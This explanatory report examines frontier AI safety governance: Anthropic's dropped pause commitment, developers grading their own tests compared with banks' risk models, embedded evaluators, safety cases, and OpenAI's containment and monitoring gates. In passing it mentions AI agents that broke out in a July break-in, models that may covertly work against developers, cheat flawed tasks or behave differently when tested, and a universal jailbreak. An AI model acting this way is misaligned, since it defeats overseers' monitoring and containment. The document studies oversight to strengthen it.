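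The change in the testing interval shows how hard it can be to tell an improvement from an excuse. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the extra time had made the tests better, and it extended the interval from three months to six. The longer interval may well have been sensible, since rushed tests can miss abilities, but it also made the rule easier for Anthropic to keep after it had missed a deadline.

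The pause commitment always had an exception, so it changed more gradually than the table suggests. Williams and Freund traced how the exception's wording changed. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it could do so if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

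Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the third version of its policy, it starts with weaker commitments and promises more only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

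Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it made the change.

Version 3.0 also replaced a threshold with a much higher one. Under the previous policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached this point. It changed the threshold two weeks later. The timing looks bad, but the rewrite had been under discussion for about a year, so it probably wasn't a reaction to those models.

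### Was the pause a promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He has expertise, because he helped METR develop the idea behind such policies in 2023, and a personal stake, because he is married to Anthropic's president. He defends the change mainly as correcting a design fault.

Karnofsky thinks public commitments work when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's goal of resisting jailbreaks that seek help with biological weapons needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared reason to help. The requirements for later levels were too remote to create urgency. They implied protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no realistic way to do this in the time available except by pausing, perhaps for years.

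He also thinks the pause commitment distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would halt the company's work, everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. He does not believe Anthropic made an unreasonable judgment, but he felt that pressure. The bank would create the same problem if a failed shutdown drill took the dispute agent out of service for three months, because the employee timing the drill would be tempted to stop the stopwatch early.

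Karnofsky also argues that there may be a long period when a developer cannot show that a model is safe and nobody can yet show that it is dangerous. If Anthropic paused during that period, he expects outsiders to consider it a false alarm and some competitors to treat it as an opportunity.

Critics reply that Anthropic benefited from a promise and then broke it. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more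 than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Hubinger maintains that he was describing the policy's limits, not promising that they would never change. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But when an employee cites a rule to reassure a critic and later points out that the company could change it at any time, the critic has good reason to discount the next reassurance. Mowshowitz adds that an earlier understanding, that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, also had not held.

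The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz prefers an open admission to a quiet breach and does not want the company to pause only because it once said it would. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, concedes that the company misjudged how much progress there would be on policy and coordination. They still disagree about whether the old commitment restrained the company even though it could be revised. Karnofsky thinks most of its force came from having a public goal that would be embarrassing to miss, and that the new roadmap still sets such a goal. Mowshowitz thinks much of the good the commitments did came from Anthropic treating breaking them as a serious matter, and that the company has now given this up.

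Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but it would have lost its position. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, but it would then have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

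Williams and Freund worry mainly that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report will attract far less attention than a pause would, and that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their commitments without becoming more open. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some developers' commitments had weakened. Williams and Freund would have liked more promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

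I think Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments is the strongest argument for the change. But it is at least as good an argument for replacing an automatic pause with a consequence the company could bear, such as a fixed delay of a few weeks, as it is for having no automatic delay.

### The threshold arrives

Zinner reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pause commitment, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The commitment might have mattered at this point, because the threshold's definition is close to that of the highest research threshold in the old policy, though Anthropic has revised the wording twice since February. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, reaching that level would have called for security against state-backed attackers.

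Under the new framework, Anthropic chose its own response. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The company said no security incident had prompted the delay, which was in addition to the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported the same day.

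Karnofsky's supporters can point out that Anthropic declared the threshold met, which a company with an automatic pause would have been reluctant to do, and then slowed down anyway. Critics can reply that the company decided how long to wait and has not published a test that would end the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants the industry to slow down.

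In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that significantly hurt the company. Whether six weeks qualifies is debatable. According to Lotz, Amodei considers it very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage.

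Some evidence also suggests that removing the automatic pause did not make Anthropic quick to declare the threshold met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic's declaration came almost four months late. Even without an automatic pause, a company may have reasons to hesitate, such as avoiding bad publicity shortly before it sells shares to the public.

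### Who can see the decay

When a developer rewrites its policy, outsiders can see what it has changed. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences, and for most updates it also posts a copy with the changes marked. Its August Risk Report has a section on policy changes since the previous report. The company also keeps an archive of safety goals it has completed or substantially altered, with their original wording and target dates, so readers can check whether it met a goal or made it easier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also intends to publish a separate framework on the speed of research.

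A developer can also loosen a framework by interpreting it more generously, which is much harder to see than a change to the text. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore read every revision of the threshold's definition but cannot check most of the evidence on whether Anthropic has met it.

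A checklist can go stale without visibly changing. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator applied the same equations every quarter, and a reader comparing the 2002 and 2008 models would have found no change to report. The people most likely to notice are those who do the work, such as the nurse who ticks the box for introductions or the bank employee who approves a claim in nine seconds. They have little reason to mention it, and a manager who sees complete forms has little reason to ask.

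Outsiders can detect this kind of decay by comparing compliance against results, but they need many results. Urbach and colleagues used data from more than 215,000 operations. The bank handles enough disputes to make a similar comparison, but a developer trying to prevent catastrophes lacks the outcomes to do so.

Either kind of gate can go stale or be loosened. The fixed rules in Anthropic's first policy went stale, and bank supervisors loosened their guidance in April 2026. A bank can also loosen its own gate without telling anyone, for example by renewing the same exception every year.

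The bank can use its planted errors to detect that a control is becoming less effective before a customer is harmed. Suppose reviewers catch 36 of the 40 errors in the first year, 31 in the second and 22 in the third. The review forms are complete in all three years, but the share of errors caught has fallen from 90% to 55%.

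## Who checks the developer's own assessment

Planted errors reveal a weak control only if the person counting them is willing to report a bad result. At the invented bank, that person may work for the head of card services, who wants to keep the dispute agent in use. Frontier developers assess models they intend to sell, so they have the same conflict of interest with more money at stake. The closest precedent is in banking, where supervisors have let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need.

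### Banks that estimated their own risk

*Capital* is shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Supervisors require a minimum amount, and banks usually want to hold as little as possible, because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. The first international rules, from 1988, required the same percentage of capital for every ordinary loan to a company. The second set, Basel II, allowed a bank with an approved model to base the amount on its own estimates, including each borrower's probability of default.

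Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to companies and expects 2% of them to default within a year. Under standard assumptions about loan length and losses after default, the Basel II formula requires about $92 million of capital. If the bank lowers its estimate to 1%, the requirement falls to about $74 million, which frees $18 million without any change to the loans. If capital costs the bank six percentage points a year more than borrowed money, it saves about $1.1 million a year, or it can use the freed capital to support more lending.

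Some banks seem to have lowered their estimates of default risk. German banks adopted the model-based approach in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The limits of model-based regulation*, could compare individual loans under the new approach with loans still under the old one. The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often, even though banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests the banks knew about the extra risk.

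A recession could explain part of the gap, because banks are supposed to estimate an average over good and bad years. But the published version, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), reports more underreporting among banks that gained more from it, which a recession would not explain. Large banks also benefited at the expense of smaller ones, many of which kept the old approach.

In *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, Plosser and Santos compared US banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together. If one bank gives the company a 1% chance of default and another gives it 2%, at least one is wrong. Across a bank's whole portfolio, the difference was as large as one percentage point, the same as in the $1 billion example. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, even after the researchers allowed for some banks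 being permanently more optimistic than others.

Worse modelling alone probably doesn't explain why banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates, because careless errors should produce estimates that are too high as well as too low. Plosser and Santos found in *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, the later version of their study, that the link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Underestimating risk saves banks the most capital on large and risky loans, and outsiders find it hardest to dispute estimates for opaque ones. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, so they probably contained less information as well as being too low.

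### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how a model can pass a review and still be wrong. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had made large bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders called one of its traders the "London Whale" because his positions were so big. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

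In January 2012, the office's value-at-risk went over its limit for several days. Executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit while they waited for a new model, which the office had developed itself. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the office's reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. The office was now within its limit without having sold anything. It kept buying, and the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

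On 10 May, the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion and went back to the old model. Under that model, the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter was $129 million, compared with the $67 million the bank had reported in April. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

The bank's own task force later found that employees had run the new model by manually copying data between spreadsheets, and that one formula was wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 4% to 5%, the correct answer is 1 ÷ 4.5, or 22%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. This probably made markets look about half as volatile as they were, and so lowered the value-at-risk.

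JPMorgan's Model Review Group was responsible for effective challenge, and federal guidance on how to do this had been available for nine months. The group had the expertise to find the error. But the trading office was over its limit and wanted a quick answer, and the task force found some evidence that this pressure sped up the review. The group relied largely on the office's test results. It also did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's, because it assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. It knew about the manual spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate them, which the office never fully did.

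A reviewer with real influence could have asked why the new model, built by an office that was over its risk limit, halved that office's measured risk. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would have shown how far apart their estimates were, and recalculating a few rates by hand would have revealed the faulty formula. The reviewer could also have withheld approval until the office automated the spreadsheets. A backtest would have been too slow, since it needs about a year of results and the office lost its first $2 billion in little more than four months.

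### When a developer marks its own test

A frontier developer chooses the test, runs it, interprets the score and earns money if the model goes on sale. Suppose a developer expects to earn $40 million a month from its model and needs three months to build safeguards. Its rule requires them before release if the model breaks into at least 60 of 200 simulated hospital networks. The model breaks into 68, which costs the developer $120 million in delayed sales. If the model had broken into 59, the developer could have released it at once.

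The score could fall from 68 to 59 without anyone lying. The testers could allow fewer attempts per network, stop looking for better prompts once the score was low enough, or question only the results they dislike. If a model's true success rate is 34%, it will break into fewer than 60 networks about 10% of the time by luck. Each decision to repeat the test may look reasonable if the developer blames a disappointing score on a fault in the test. But repeating it up to twice and stopping at the first score below 60 raises the chance of such a score to about 28%.

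This bias is harder to measure in AI developers than in banks. Plosser and Santos could compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower, but competing developers do not assess each other's unreleased models. The closest substitute is an outside assessment of the same models. METR, for example, found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the AI research threshold months before the company said so, but one disagreement is not enough to establish a pattern.

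Developers sometimes decide against their own commercial interest. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported in late September that OpenAI had cancelled a release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. A developer can also lose customers and face lawsuits over an unsafe model, so its commercial interests do not all favour a quick release. It has the least commercial reason for caution when the harm would fall on strangers and nobody could trace it to the model.

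### Checks inside the companies

OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive colleagues' criticisms of each Risk Report before they decide whether to approve it. They must then pass those criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

Anthropic also has rules to protect employees who report breaches of its policy. Employees can choose who receives their report, and the options include an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

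These protections matter because a developer employs its own internal critics. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired safety staff involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Three of them published a letter disputing allegations about why they were fired, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for their findings, but it could make the remaining staff more careful about what they write down.

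People also dispute what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

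According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's main concern is that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more. That could matter for a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's computers to get help with a weapon. Jain could combine what the separate leaders know if they tell her enough. The organisation chart doesn't show whether she can stop a launch that the company's leaders want.

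### When Anthropic must use outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge whether its conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

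Anthropic based its November declaration on its overall pace of progress, not on any single released model. Whether the next report needs a review could therefore depend on how the company interprets its own rule.

The policy's requirements for a reviewer resemble those for effective challenge in the 2011 bank guidance:

- *Competence:* reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous abilities and must know how such tests can mislead.
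- *Incentives:* a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it. The individual reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.
- *Influence:* the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, and Anthropic asks for a public report within 30 days. The company does not have to follow the recommendations.

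Reviewers see nearly all of the report, because Anthropic may redact their copy only to comply with the law or to protect its legal rights. They may publish criticism of the company's conduct as well as of the report. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do. By then the chief executive may already have approved it, and reviewers may be criticising a decision the company has already carried out. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier and says it may later require this.

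The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures works like a checklist audit. A reviewer could confirm that the company published every report on time without checking whether any of them was correct.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers used to see models mainly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company, for example on whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

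For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

On 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, about its work with four organisations. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

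| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed for that run |
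| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce has set out the conditions of its pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. The public might therefore not learn about a serious problem in an unreleased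 model, even though the committee would.

Apollo is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks in October, but OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot access the logs, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

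Critics focused on how the pilot differed from Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is likely to discourage employees with the most serious concerns from contacting Apollo.

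OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, but thinks it falls short of the pledge. He considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which would be awkward for an independent assessor.

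By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing what they had agreed to. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and objected to Apollo trying to influence a decision while talks continued. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

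The scope matters because Apollo set out to test four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developer while OpenAI's staff were using them. Even complete training records cannot settle that claim. Nightingale also considers the access insufficient to test the claims, but it is Von Arx's group and so not a second, independent critic. The talks may still widen the access. If they do not, Apollo can say publicly which claims it could not assess, which an ordinary contractor might not have the right to do.

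### Who has a supervisor's powers

Bank supervisors can read a bank's records, question its staff and order it to change. In January 2013, the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered JPMorgan to improve its risk management, including how it developed and used models, and the bank later paid US and British regulators $920 million. Supervisors can also compare the defaults a bank predicted with the defaults that followed.

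These powers did not prevent the failures. German banks needed their supervisor's approval to use their own models and still underestimated defaults. The Senate investigators criticised the OCC for not following up after JPMorgan disclosed the breached limits and the new model in its routine reports.

No single body has powers over frontier models comparable to a bank supervisor's and uses them routinely. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise but works with developers by agreement. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, whereas a bank supervisor in that position could insist on a retest.

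The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines. Enforcement is due to start in August 2026. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Neither law has been in force long enough to show whether regulators will challenge a developer's judgment about a particular model.

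The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, want different things from governments. According to Faisal, OpenAI resists publicly led oversight because it thinks the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and prefers to invite outside assessors. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI's point about capacity has some merit, but the GPT-5.5 case suggests that expertise isn't all that is missing, since the British testers found the weakness but still could not check the fix.

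Some of the claims that support a safety decision can be checked against results, although developers have no record of the worst harms comparable to a lender's record of loan defaults. Bounty hunters can test a claim that filters stop 98% of jailbreaks, and investigators can search the logs for attempts to get around a monitor. Those searches miss any attempt that nobody recognises, so outsiders need to design some of them.

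### Whether a checklist is harder to bend

One response to the banks' biased estimates is to have banks estimate less. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Behn, Haselmann and Vig argue that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Under a fixed requirement of 8%, the bank with $1 billion of company loans would need $80 million of capital whatever it thought of its borrowers. The dispute agent's refund limit also leaves little room for judgment. Two people might disagree about whether a hacking test brought out the best a model could do, but they will agree on whether the payment system blocks a refund of $501, even if one of them wants the agent to stay in service.

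The drawback of a fixed rule is that it ignores differences that matter. If a bank must hold the same capital against every company loan, it can earn more by lending to the riskiest companies, which pay the highest interest. Similarly, if every AI model needed the same safeguards, a developer would gain nothing by finding out that one of its models was more dangerous than the others.

A checklist also leaves room for self-serving judgment, because somebody decides what counts as evidence. At JPMorgan, an auditor could have correctly ticked "independent group has approved the model" in February 2012. At the invented bank, the head of card services could hold the shutdown drill on a quiet Sunday with her best employee on duty. She could tell reviewers which week to expect the planted errors, or give the auditor 60 decisions with unusually tidy logs. Every record would be genuine, but together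 they would make the controls look better than they are.

Unexpected requests make it harder to prepare evidence in advance. The auditor can pick the 60 decisions herself and start the drill without warning. An outside assessor can similarly choose which of a developer's training records to read, if the developer allows it.

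## Gates that combine both approaches

The dispute agent can be unsafe even if every record in its file is genuine, because nobody had to explain why the records together show that it is safe. A *safety case* supplies that explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear power and other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

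### How a safety case works

The argument starts with a *top claim* about one system in one use. Sub-claims support it, and each has its own evidence. Its writers also state how a sub-claim could turn out to be false.

The bank's top claim might be that, for the next six months, the agent can refund up to $500 per dispute without an employee's approval, and that uncaught errors will harm no more than 20 customers a month.

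| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only card transactions and refunds | Its permissions; 50 failed attempts to open other records | A model that is better at hacking might succeed |
| It cannot pay more than $500 per dispute | A rule in the payment system | A customer could split one purchase into two disputes |
| It decides most disputes correctly | It matched two experienced employees in 437 of 460 clear cases | Few of those cases were in Spanish |
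| Employees catch most of its errors | They found 36 of 40 planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Staff can stop it quickly | A shutdown drill | The drill took place on a quiet Sunday |

Most of this evidence comes from the control catalogue, but addressing the doubt in the first row requires a capability measurement. If the developer reports that the next version is much better at breaking into computers, the 50 failed attempts with the old version no longer support the sub-claim.

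A developer can argue in either of two ways that its model won't help criminals attack a hospital. It can use capability tests to show that the model lacks the ability, or tests of its safeguards to show that they stop criminals from using that ability. Once OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, it could make only the second argument.

A safety case also makes it clearer how a failed control affects the top claim. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors a month. If employees catch 90% of them, 10 customers are harmed and the top claim holds. If they catch only 55%, 45 customers are harmed and the claim is false, even if every other control works. The structure limits how confident a reviewer should be. If she is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, and her doubts are independent, she should be only 77% sure that all five are true.

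*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's frontier model. The bank would therefore need its own case, because a developer's argument about biological weapons doesn't show that a refund will reach the right account.

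### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply the idea to reinforcement learning runs, before there is a product to approve. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn, describes three technical layers that the documents should cover:

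- *Alignment training:* the team looks for flawed tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and tracks whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- *Containment:* several barriers surround the model, a red team keeps attacking them, and the company stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring:* monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, training pauses automatically.

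When the document is finished, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

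The vetoes give reviewers the influence recommended in bank guidance on effective challenge, but they may add less protection than they seem to. If three reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is about 94%. But all three read the same document, so if it omits something, all three may miss it. The dissent report is useful because its author is supposed to look for what is missing. According to 卜's report, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

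Anthropic uses a looser standard, a "strong argument" that risk is low, although its Risk Reports already resemble safety cases. This standard lets a developer replace an outdated control without rewriting its policy, but "strong" has no fixed meaning, and the people who run Anthropic decide whether an argument is strong enough. OpenAI wants the argument before a run continues, whereas an Anthropic Risk Report may describe models that people have used for months.

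### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, the work became a paperwork exercise, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that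 the job was complete. QinetiQ supported the work when it should have objected.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them *risk cases*, so that authors would start by looking for danger. Under his six principles, a case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. "Home-grown" means that the system's operators do much of the work themselves instead of leaving it to a contractor. He warned that authors who start from the claim "this aircraft is safe" may collect evidence for it without analysing the risk, and that numerical probabilities can look more exact than they are. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority, which the ministry set up in 2010.

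These remedies suit AI quite well. A language model can write 300 plausible pages in an afternoon, so a long safety case is even weaker evidence of careful thought than it was in 2005. The dispute agent's managers could also repeat the Nimrod team's mistake after a year without serious complaints. One drawback of home-grown cases is that the people who know a system best often have the most to gain from its approval. OpenAI's dissent report partly addresses this, since a second person has the job of attacking the argument.

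A dissent report doesn't give its author enough time to think. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports on David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay published on 3 October, five days after the guidelines, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and argued that it rushed from launch to launch with too little time for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. One former employee's account isn't enough to establish how carefully OpenAI works, but Robinson's complaint is similar to Haddon-Cave's. A rushed team can complete every section of a safety case without looking hard for what might go wrong.

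### OpenAI's three stages

In November, OpenAI described a sequence of gates for moving a model from research to use by staff and then to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The table draws on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

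| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI tests | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet | The barriers, which teams of its own strongest models try to break | All activity by frontier models; a job stops automatically if the model reaches the internet |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Before entry: the model's alignment, and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions | All activity by frontier models, especially attempts to send out confidential data |
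| Release | Whatever customers let it use | Before entry: more safety tests, automated attacks, alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside tests | Most uses; investigators also look for patterns across accounts |

The sequence combines both approaches. Network barriers and off switches are ordinary controls that work whether or not the model is aligned. Alignment tests assess the model itself. OpenAI relies on containment during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It relies more on alignment once staff start using the model, because a model that can't access the company's code is of little use to the company's programmers.

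Staff use resembles the limited, monitored start that a bank might choose, but it limits the number of users more than the possible damage. A model with access to source code and internal systems could do serious harm with only one user. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a large change in risk.

OpenAI uses records of earlier work and past incidents in its gates. Before staff use a new model, the company replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. Before release, it reviews the alerts from staff use. After the July break-in, in which agents cooperated, it began testing its barriers with teams of models. The company also investigates failed safeguards even when no harm resulted, and any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

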